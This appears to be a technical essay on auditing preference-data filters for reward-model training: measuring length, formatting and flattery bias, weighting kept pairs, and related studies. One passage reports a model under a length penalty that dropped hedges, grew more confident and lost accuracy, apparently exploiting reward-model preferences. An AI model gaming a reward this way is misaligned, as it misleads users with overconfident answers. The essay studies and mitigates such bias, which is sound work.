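Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a simple greeting or a request to describe products without any product data, and some of the flagged pairs had correct labels. This may help explain why removing pairs did better than flipping their labels, since flipping cannot fix a bad prompt and makes correct labels wrong. The filter was therefore selecting prompts as well as correcting labels. Without verified labels, they could not measure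 how many errors each method found or how many correct labels it flagged.

They did not measure whether cleaning changed the trained models' reliance on length, formatting or flattery. Their other main result was how often GPT-4o judged a trained model's responses at least as good as those of a model trained on uncleaned data. They told GPT-4o to consider the level of detail, which could favour longer answers.

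The reward model used for scoring may also share preferences with the committee. According to Liu and colleagues, that model and most of the committee's models build on Skywork's earlier reward models or data. But removal by majority vote also scored highest on all four datasets with OffsetBias, a reward model trained on data designed to reduce such biases. A shared preference is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, though this result does not show how the cleaned datasets changed. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may introduce biases or remove minority viewpoints. They released code for all 13 methods, so other researchers could compare the lengths of chosen and rejected responses before and after cleaning without collecting new labels.

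## Auditing a filtered dataset

A developer can check a filter by comparing the pairs it kept with the pairs it rejected, and then comparing reward models trained with and without the filter. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, but no published work seems to apply all of them to one preference filter.

### Saving the records

The audit depends on information that developers often throw away. They should save the whole pool, including both responses to each prompt, every individual vote and the score for each response. For each rejected pair, they should record which filter removed it and why. If a filter involves chance, they should also record the probability that it would keep each pair.

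If the unfiltered pool is missing, another dataset cannot stand in for it as a baseline. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) describes a toolkit that measures how strongly a preference dataset favours traits such as verbosity or politeness. The strength of the preference for more verbose responses was 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in votes from a public chatbot arena, with no confidence interval wider than 0.05. Because the values differ this much between datasets, a developer who measured 0.30 in a filtered dataset could not tell from them whether the filter had raised it.

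A pipeline with several filters needs a record at every stage. A large-margin filter may favour pairs in which the longer response is better, and a later filter for disagreement may favour pairs in which the shorter one is better. These biases could cancel out, so that the final dataset looks balanced until someone changes one of the filters.

### Comparing the data before and after each filter

For each attribute, the developer calculates how often the response with more of it is preferred, excluding pairs where both have the same amount. A program can count words or list items, but flattery has to be rated by a human or AI judge, whose errors affect the results.

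The developer also randomises the order of the two responses and calculates the correlation between the attribute gap and the quality gap. This requires a quality measure that does not come from the filter's scorer, such as expert ratings, checked answers to mathematics problems or test results for code. If the quality measure also favours length, it will correlate with length even where true quality does not.

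The two figures can move separately. Flipping labels changes the win rate but leaves the responses, and so the correlation, exactly as they were.

When the filter runs before labelling, the rejected pairs have no labels. The developer can still compare their attribute gaps and scores with those of the kept pairs, but needs to label a random sample of the rejected pairs to compare win rates.

### Looking for attributes nobody has named

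A list of suspect attributes will miss anything the developer did not think of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find attributes automatically. They convert each response in a pair to a text embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning), subtract one embedding from the other, and train a small neural network to represent the difference using a few of 32 features. A language model then describes each feature in words. With length held constant, in public votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), responses with headings, lists and bold text won 19 percentage points more often, and refusals won 31 points less often.

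Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can *measure*, because its paired responses differ in the relevant way, from those that its labels *express*. A filter can change either. For example, an agreement filter can remove evidence about length without changing how often the longer response wins. A developer can find the measurable preferences without labels, and so can compare them before and after a filter that runs before labelling. When auditing for length, however, the developer should switch off Movva and colleagues' optional control for length.

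*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to search for surface patterns. The model receives examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The method tests every pattern against the labels on one part of the data, corrects for the number of tests, and repeats the test on a held-out part. A developer could run the surviving programs on both the pool and the kept set.

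Ravuru and Srivastava applied this search to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). Length predicted the label even in the Ties subset, where a response much longer than its prompt had twice the odds of being rejected. This subset consists of 102 handmade questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The rejected responses are wrong answers, so the labels are not tied, despite the subset's name. Ravuru and Srivastava connect the result to the known tendency of reward models to favour length, but the association here runs in the opposite direction.

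Another pattern from the same subset shows a weakness in the replication test. Responses that named a Harry Potter house had 3.6 times the odds of being correct. This pattern probably comes from a single question with four right answers. It could replicate because the method splits the data into two parts balanced by label, without keeping all answers to a question together. An audit should put every pair from the same prompt in the same part.

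UNMASK does not isolate the effect of filtering. Malik and colleagues narrowed about 3,000 prompts to 1,865 while building the benchmark, but Ravuru and Srivastava searched only the finished version. They also did not test whether any reward model had learned the patterns.

Their experiments on text classifiers suggest that this last step matters. They found ten patterns in a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, then used a language model to edit the patterns out of individual examples. A classifier built on BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and one built on RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. One pattern raised the odds of a label tenfold in the data, but neither classifier relied on it.

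### Comparing reward models on edited pairs

To see how a filter affects a reward model, the developer trains one model on the kept set and another on a random subset of the pool of the same size. If the sizes differed, the smaller training set could itself change the model's behaviour. The developer should repeat the training with several random seeds and several random subsets, since two models can differ by chance. Qi and colleagues compared such subsets by overall benchmark score, which can hide a change in the weight the model gives to one attribute.

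A more direct test uses pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute. Some edits are exact, such as when Moya and colleagues deleted emojis. Lengthening a response requires a language model, which may change other attributes too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how much these unwanted changes can matter. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to change whether they began with a vowel. The first letter should not have affected the reward model's scores. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so comparing originals with rewrites made an opening vowel appear to lower the score, and this apparent effect grew with the number of typos.

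The solution is to rewrite each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and to compare only the two rewritten versions. Rewriting corrected the typos in both versions, so the estimated effect stayed near zero however many typos the researchers had added. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Another experiment used sets of 9,374 film reviews, selected so that length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. Each set was scored with the same sentiment classifier, which should have ignored length. Comparing the average scores of long and short reviews gave a length effect that grew with the correlation, while the double rewrite again gave an effect near zero. A developer can therefore measure an attribute's effect by editing responses from the kept set, without the filter's correlation biasing the result.

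The method assumes that rewriting introduces the same unwanted changes in both directions, and that these changes add to the reward without interacting with the attribute. The first assumption may fail for length, because a model asked to lengthen an answer can add useful facts that it would not remove when shortening one. Someone should read a sample of the pairs to check for this.

The edited pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were also double rewrites, covering length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated the correlation between having more of an attribute and being preferred, which averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models across the five attributes. In the length test, reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time.

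These averages are informative, but the test was too small to measure modest changes. After the researchers retrained the reward models to reduce their bias toward length, the models chose the longer version less often, by 15.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 29.7). In the published prompts, the instruction for undoing list formatting is the same as the one for undoing flattery, which looks like a copying error.

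Like UNMASK, this work does not isolate the effect of filtering. All four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference data, and the paper includes no models trained on an unfiltered version of it. A filter audit would give the same edited pairs to models trained on the kept set and to models trained on random subsets. This comparison needs no human judgements, so the audit can use thousands of pairs.

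### When cleaner labels look like a distortion

Suppose that the longer response wins more often after filtering. This does not prove collider bias, because removing labelling errors strengthens every real preference in the data. If a share e of labels is wrong at random, and the longer response is truly better in a share p of pairs, then it wins a share

p + e(1 − 2p)

of the recorded labels. With p = 65% and e = 20%, the recorded win rate is 59%. A filter that removed only the wrong labels would bring it back to 65%, and the dataset would be more accurate than before.

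Errors of this kind pull every win rate towards 50%, so removing them cannot shift a rate that starts at exactly 50%. But real errors may be more common on some prompts than on others. Raters might prefer long answers for some kinds of prompt and short answers for others, and make more mistakes where they prefer long ones. The overall win rate of long answers could then start at 50% and rise as the filter removed mistakes.

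Fresh labels can show whether a filter removed random labeling mistakes or selected certain kinds of pairs. The developer draws random samples of kept and rejected pairs and has careful judges relabel them without seeing the original label or the filter's decision. The judges should not share the scorer's preferences. If the filter only removed random mistakes, the judges should prefer the longer response equally often in both samples. If the filter selected pairs in which longer responses are better, the judges will prefer the longer response more often in the kept sample.

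The table adds new labels to the earlier example in which 20% of labels are wrong at random and the filter drops any label the scorer contradicts. For the scorer with random errors, the longer response is now truly better in 65% of pairs. The example with the scorer that favours length is unchanged.

| How often the longer response wins | Scorer with random errors | Scorer that favours length |
|---|---|---|
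| Pool, original labels | 59% | 50% |
| Kept pairs, original labels | 64% | 60% |
| Kept pairs, new labels | 65% | 56% |
| Rejected pairs, new labels | 65% | 35% |

Both filters raise the recorded win rate, and only the new labels show how they differ. The new labels also show that about six points of the second filter's ten-point rise come from which pairs survived, and about four from the remaining wrong labels, all of which favour the longer response.

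In the closest real example, Liu and colleagues had people check kept and flipped pairs. Splitting those judgements by which response was longer would have provided much of this comparison.

A difference between the kept and rejected samples doesn't prove that the filter responds to length, because a filter that ignores length can also produce one. If quality and length have a correlation of 0.3 in the normal model, the longer response is better in 60% of the pool. Keeping only the pairs whose quality gap exceeds one standard deviation raises this to 68%, because the longer response is more often the better one when the gap is large. To check for this effect, the developer can group pairs by the size of their quality gap. A filter that responds only to quality should leave the share of pairs in which the longer response is better unchanged within each group. Errors in the quality measure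 make this check less reliable because they put some pairs in the wrong group.

The developer can also use the reward models to recognise the false alarm. Removing random errors makes a model more confident about everything, much as requiring unanimity stretches the reward scale. To check for this, the developer can make another set of edited pairs in which one version contains a factual error, then divide the reward difference for length by the reward difference for the error. If both differences grow in proportion, cleaner labels are enough to explain the change. If the ratio rises, the model has come to rely more on length relative to accuracy.

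### How many pairs the audit needs

Suppose the longer response wins 50% of 1,600 pairs sampled before filtering and 55% of 1,600 different pairs sampled after it. If all the pairs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 1,600 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,600) ≈ 0.0176,

so the change of five percentage points is about 2.8 standard errors. If the filter had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 200 comparisons.

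The formula does not apply directly when the kept set is part of the pool, because the same pairs then count on both sides. The solution is to compare the kept pairs with the rejected ones. If the filter keeps a share k of the pool, then

kept rate − pool rate = (1 − k) × (kept rate − rejected rate).

For example, suppose a filter keeps 1,600 pairs from a pool of 3,200, and the longer response wins 50% of the pool and 55% of the kept set. The longer response must then win 45% of the rejected pairs. The ten-point gap between kept and rejected pairs is about 5.7 standard errors. Comparing the kept set with the pool as if they were independent samples would give only 3.3.

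A developer who measures every pair knows the change in that dataset exactly. The standard error then indicates whether the filter would probably do the same to new pairs from the same source.

Pairs that share a prompt or a response are not independent either. With m pairs for each prompt and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the effective number of pairs is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Five responses to one prompt form ten pairs, so even a correlation of 0.1 makes 1,600 pairs equivalent to about 840 and reduces the 2.8 standard errors in the first example to 2.1. Resampling whole prompts rather than single pairs gives a standard error that accounts for this correlation.

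Testing many attributes also raises the chance of a false alarm. A result of 2.8 standard errors would not meet the usual 5% threshold after a simple correction for 20 attributes. A developer can use a less strict correction, as Ravuru and Srivastava do, or confirm the result on pairs from prompts that the first test did not use.

Relabelling is probably the most expensive step, but detecting large distortions takes few labels. With 100 kept pairs and 100 rejected pairs relabelled, the 21-point gap in the last column of the table would be about three standard errors from zero. For smaller effects, relabelling 1,600 pairs of each kind (3,200 in total) would cost $1,600 at the 50 cents per human-checked pair that Liu and colleagues assume in a sample budget.

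### Trying the audit on a known distortion

A developer can test the audit by running it on filters with known effects. It should flag a filter that drops half of the pairs whose shorter response is better, at least if the sample is large enough, but not one that keeps pairs at random.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports a test of this kind for an audit of criteria that predict people's preferences. The researchers planted a token that predicted the label and disguised it as a meaningful criterion. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a criterion ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.50 is chance. The disguised criterion had an AUC of 0.70 overall but exactly 0.50 within groups that held the suspect feature constant. A genuine quality criterion had an AUC of 0.59 both overall and within groups. In a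 sample skewed by era, the AUC fell from 0.75 overall to 0.53 within groups, so the comparison also revealed an association created by selection.

The statistical tests flagged none of 112 quality criteria, but they flagged only 6 of 68 nuisance criteria. A separate blind review of what each criterion measured identified the rest. A filter audit that uses only automatic tests could likewise miss most of the attributes it is meant to find, even if it produces few false positives.

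## Correcting the selection or avoiding it

A developer whose audit finds a distortion can often correct it by giving some kept pairs more weight in training. This works only if the filter gave every kind of pair some chance of being kept, so the developer has to plan for it before filtering. The developer can instead change the filter so that it doesn't cause the distortion, or add pairs that reduce it.

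### Weighting each pair by its chance of survival

*Inverse-probability weighting* gives each kept pair a weight inversely proportional to its chance of being kept. For the invented filter, the weights are 1 for pairs whose longer response is better and 2 for the rest, which brings the longer response's share of wins from two thirds back to one half. In training, the developer multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by its weight. For the crude reward model whose only input is length, the length bonus then falls from 0.69 to zero.

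Weighting can also correct a filter that depends on labels. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the kept pairs alone are not enough to recover the original label probabilities in this case, but recording each pair's chance of being kept supplies the missing information. For example, a developer could randomly drop 90% of the labels that a scorer contradicts and give the remaining 10% a weight of 10.

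Someone who inherits a dataset has to estimate these probabilities, and the estimates may be poor. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines a score for how faithful a language model's written reasoning is. The score was 0.507 on all questions but about 0.58 on those the model answered correctly. Weights based on the number of reasoning steps closed 23% of this gap, and a more flexible version closed 34%. Presumably the number of steps captured only part of what determined whether the model answered correctly.

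### Why a hard cut-off is permanent

A hard cut-off gives some pairs no chance of being kept, so their weight, one divided by that chance, is undefined, and none of them remain to be weighted. For example, a filter that keeps only pairs with far-apart scores discards every pair with close scores. In the normal model, the shorter response is better in 62% of the discarded pairs, but the kept pairs contain no evidence of this. A developer could still weight the kept pairs so that long and short responses win equally often, but would have to assume that they did so in the unfiltered pool.

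The solution is to keep a random share of the pairs below the cut-off. Suppose a filter keeps the 3,173 pairs out of 10,000 whose scores are furthest apart, plus a random 10% of the rest. Each of these 683 random pairs gets a weight of 10. Such unequal weights make estimates less precise, because a few pairs now have a large influence on the result. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

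(3,173 + 6,830)² / (3,173 + 68,300) ≈ 1,400.

The 3,856 kept pairs therefore carry about as much information as 1,400 equally weighted ones. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which weighting removes the bias but adds variance.

Smaller weights are a compromise. The table shows the normal model applied to this example, where the scorer is Q + 0.5L and raters judge quality with some error. The effect of length is again in units of measured quality.

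| Weight on each random pair | Effect of length | Longer response is better | Correct labels | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no random pairs) | 0.24 | 77% | 88% | 3,173 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 70% | 85% | 3,856 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 61% | 81% | 2,930 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 56% | 78% | 2,140 |
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 1,400 |

Full weights also bring back the pool's labelling errors, and the developer may have added the filter to avoid those errors. More careful labelling would help, but both groups need it. If only the low-margin pairs had accurate labels, the weighted data would slightly favour short responses, because the shorter response is usually better in that group.

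A developer who plans to apply full weights from the start would do better to label 3,856 random pairs. With a softer filter, the correction reduces the effective sample size much less. Keeping a random half of the low-margin pairs and giving each a weight of 2 leaves 6,587 pairs, with an effective sample size of about 5,940.

### Weights for active selection

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, worked out the correct weights for a developer who chooses examples one at a time and never picks the same one twice. If the developer will label M examples from a pool of N, the weight on the m-th is

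v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the probability of choosing that example at that step. Random selection makes every weight 1. If the developer will label 1,000 of 10,000 examples, and the first one had half the probability that random selection would have given it, its weight is about 1.9. The weight is a little below 2 because an example that misses one draw can still be chosen in a later one.

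The method requires every unlabelled example to have a non-zero probability of being selected. Otherwise, the estimated loss leaves out the contribution of examples that can't be selected. A rule that always takes the top-ranked example can meet this requirement by sometimes choosing at random or by turning its scores into selection probabilities.

In linear regression, the weights produced nearly the same line as labelling the whole pool. The researchers also trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. The weights removed the bias from the network's estimated loss, but training with them made its predictions slightly worse.

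Farquhar and colleagues explain this result by overfitting. A flexible network fits its training examples too well, which makes its loss look too low. Active selection favours difficult examples, which makes the loss look too high, so the two errors partly cancel. If they are right, there is less reason to leave a large-margin filter uncorrected, because it favours easy pairs and its error would add to the one from overfitting. The experiment did not include such a filter or measure reliance on an irrelevant attribute.

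### Whether weights work in language models

Later work has mostly used these weights to test language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to estimate a fixed model's error from a few labelled examples, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compares adapted versions with random sampling. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights for such tests because overfitting to the chosen examples is not a concern. An audit could use the weights for the same reason.

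Weighting is less certain to work in training, because a large network can eventually fit every example regardless of its weight. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced networks early in training but mattered less with each pass through the data once the network could separate the classes. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), researchers had shown this failure only for losses with exponential tails. The Bradley-Terry loss has such a tail. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

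*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reweighted datasets of sentence pairs to weaken associations between particular words and labels, then trained RoBERTa-large models on the reweighted data. For SNLI and QQP, evidence of bias in the models was weaker after reweighting but still strong (p-values of at most 0.000012). For QNLI, the models showed no strong evidence of bias with or without reweighting.

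Weighting may work better for reward models, because developers often train them on each pair only once. Weights can still have an effect if training ends before that effect fades, as the title of *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) suggests. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for selection in reward models trained on clicks, copies and skips, which users are more likely to give to some responses than to others. The paper models these differences and reports accurate reward models on several datasets. None of these papers applies inverse-probability weights to a filtered set of preference pairs.

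### Selecting within groups of similar length gap

A developer can use a simple method to balance lengths, grouping the pairs by length gap and keeping the same share of each group, but this barely reduces the bias. In the normal model, if the developer keeps the 32% of pairs with the largest margins in every group, the longer response is still better in 75% of the kept pairs, compared with 77% without groups. Within each group, the scorer's credit for length still helps pairs pass the cut-off when the longer response is better.

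The groups become useful if the developer also changes the ranking. The developer measures each score gap as the longer response's score minus the shorter one's, subtracts the group's average gap, and keeps the pairs furthest from zero in either direction. With narrow groups in the normal model, this removes exactly the credit for length, and the longer response is better in half of the kept pairs. If longer responses are better on average in the pool, the filter preserves that association because it leaves the average quality gap in each group unchanged.

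Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, use a related idea but construct pairs rather than select them. They divide responses into five length groups and treat those in the same group as equally long. They create some pairs that differ in content but not length, and others that differ in length but not content. After training on these pairs, their reward models favoured long responses less, and the resulting language model wrote more concisely. Pairs matched on length alone would probably not be enough, because they give a reward model no evidence against an existing preference for length.

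### Removing the attribute from the scorer or from the data

A developer can also correct the scorer. In the normal model, cutting the scorer's credit for length from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the constant in the covariance formula from 0.40 to 0.24, and setting the credit to zero removes the link. The length correction in the study of fine-grained preferences reduced the length skew of the selected pairs in this way. But if the correction is too strong, the scorer penalises length and the bias reverses.

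*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares deleting the problematic data with training a reward model that gives each response two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. The model learns to predict labels from the sum of the two scores, and a penalty discourages the quality score from correlating with the number of bold words or list items. A developer can then use the quality score alone.

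For comparison, they deleted every pair in which a response contained bold text or a list, which removed 57% of the data. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a formatted response to the same response without formatting (50% is ideal), and its accuracy on RewardBench after they removed pairs in which formatting might determine the model's choice.

| Measure | No treatment | Formatted pairs deleted | Separate scores |
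|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers bold | 89.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% |
| Prefers lists | 92.5% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| Accuracy on chat | 98.3% | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy on hard chat | 71.4% | 64.4% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy on safety | 83.1% | 75.5% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy on reasoning | 85.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% |

Both treatments removed most of the bias, but deletion also reduced accuracy. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to the smaller dataset, though they did not check this by training on a random subset of the same size.

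Zhang and colleagues conclude that passive filtering is not enough. In another of their experiments, a reward model trained only on data without formatting still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. This is weak evidence by itself, since the test used only 200 pairs and the result is about two standard errors from 50%. However, a language model trained with DPO on that reward model's judgements also used more bold text and lists than it did before training. This is likely because deleting formatted data removes the examples in which formatting makes no difference, along with those in which it misleads.

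A small amount of biased data can also produce a strong bias, even in a nearly balanced dataset. In one experiment, adding pairs that favoured bold text, equal to 0.7% of the dataset, raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%. These pairs were unusually effective because they differed only in formatting.

### Adding pairs from other prompts

The RRM method of Liu and colleagues keeps the original pairs and adds new ones. For each prompt, it borrows both responses from each of two other randomly chosen examples. Each of the prompt's own two responses is labeled as better than each of the four borrowed ones, which gives eight new pairs. The six possible pairs of borrowed responses are labeled as ties. Every response is therefore a winner for its own prompt and a loser for others, so its length or formatting alone cannot predict the result.

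Liu and colleagues applied this to about 700,000 pairs, in which the longer response had won about 60% of the time. The developers of that dataset had already removed pairs with similar scores where scores were available. To limit the number of easy examples, Liu and colleagues kept only new pairs on which an ordinary reward model's prediction was wrong by at least 0.2. The final set had 2.4 million pairs. If the longer response won half of the new pairs, it would win about 53% of all pairs.

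Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It improved by 14 points on hard chat examples but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. A language model trained with DPO on the new reward model's judgements wrote shorter responses (1,723 characters on average, down from 2,416), and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

The tied pairs contributed little. Without them, the length-controlled win rate was still 51.7%, and the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, was slightly higher, so most of the benefit must have come from pairs in which a relevant response beat an irrelevant one. This makes RRM useful when a developer cannot identify the attribute or no longer has the pool. However, it only dilutes a false association in the original pairs, and its own error-based filter could introduce another.

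### Weighting pairs by their effect on the model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) weight pairs according to how each affects the reward model. They train a model, sample many slightly altered versions of it, and measure how its losses on RM-Bench would change if a given pair counted more. They then calculate weights to improve performance on the Hard part, where the worse response has the more appealing style, at the expense of the Easy part, where style and correctness agree.

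They tested the method on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 74,508 Skywork pairs. They also tried weights that depended only on the difference in length between the winning and losing responses.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | – |
| Patterning | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| Length only (one run) | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | −9.4 points |

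The length-only weights overcorrected so much that the model did better on Hard than on Easy. The researchers did not tune these weights, so milder ones might have worked better, but the result shows the risk of balancing a dataset on one attribute without knowing how strong the correction should be. Inverse-probability weights have a more definite target because they aim to restore the distribution of the pool before selection.

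Patterning also reduced accuracy on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, from 96.3% to 52.2% in the Easy part. Wang and colleagues traced much of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had given these pairs low weights, averaging 0.27. Resetting them to 1 recovered about two thirds of the loss without reducing the gain on Hard. A second version that set targets for each subject area avoided most of the problem but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

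Weights can clearly change a large reward model that trains on each pair once. The same weights improved Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion. The method combined weighting with relabeling, however, because the researchers flipped the labels of the 5.3% of pairs that received a negative weight. The gain on Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.8 points. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips.

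### When the bias moves to another attribute

Correcting for one attribute can make a model rely more on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with Llama 3.2 3B, trained by reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model. It compares training with a length penalty of up to 8 reward points per 100 tokens to training without one.

With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A likely explanation is that the model shortened its answers by leaving out hedges, since hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident responses higher.

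This evidence comes from a penalty during reinforcement learning, not from a filtered dataset. The same could happen if a developer balances a dataset by length and the shorter responses are also more confident or more flattering. In a separate test of eight language models on posts about personal conflicts, responses that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than others.

An audit of the dataset cannot rule this out, because the problem may appear only in the responses of a language model optimised for high reward. The paper recommends optimising at least two different language models against the corrected reward model. This takes little compute if the developer generates several responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The developer then compares the accuracy, length, confidence and flattery of these responses with results from the uncorrected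 reward model.

### A decision order for building a dataset

1. **Check that the filter is worth using.** Compare it with a random subset of the same size. Oh and colleagues suggest that varied responses and a strong base model make elaborate selection redundant. If the filter does no better, use random pairs.
2. **Relabel suspicious pairs if the aim is to correct errors.** If independent judges relabel the flagged pairs and all of them stay in the dataset, there is no selection to correct.
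3. **If some pairs have to go, fix the scorer first.** Remove its credit for known attributes, or rank pairs by their distance from the average score gap in their length group.
4. **Keep a random share of the rejected pairs.** Record each pair's chance of survival. A share of 25% or 50% makes later weighting much cheaper than 10% does.
5. **Audit the kept set and add weights if it is distorted.** Start with partial weights if the filter removed many labelling errors, and check on edited pairs that the weights change the reward model.
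6. **If the rejected pairs are gone, add new ones.** Edited ties suit a known attribute that the developer can change without affecting quality, and pairs from other prompts suit an unknown one. Patterning is an option if a trusted benchmark measures the bias and the developer can afford the computation.
7. **Test a language model optimised against the result.** Measure attributes that the correction did not target, especially confidence and flattery, and return to step 3 if one of them has become worse.
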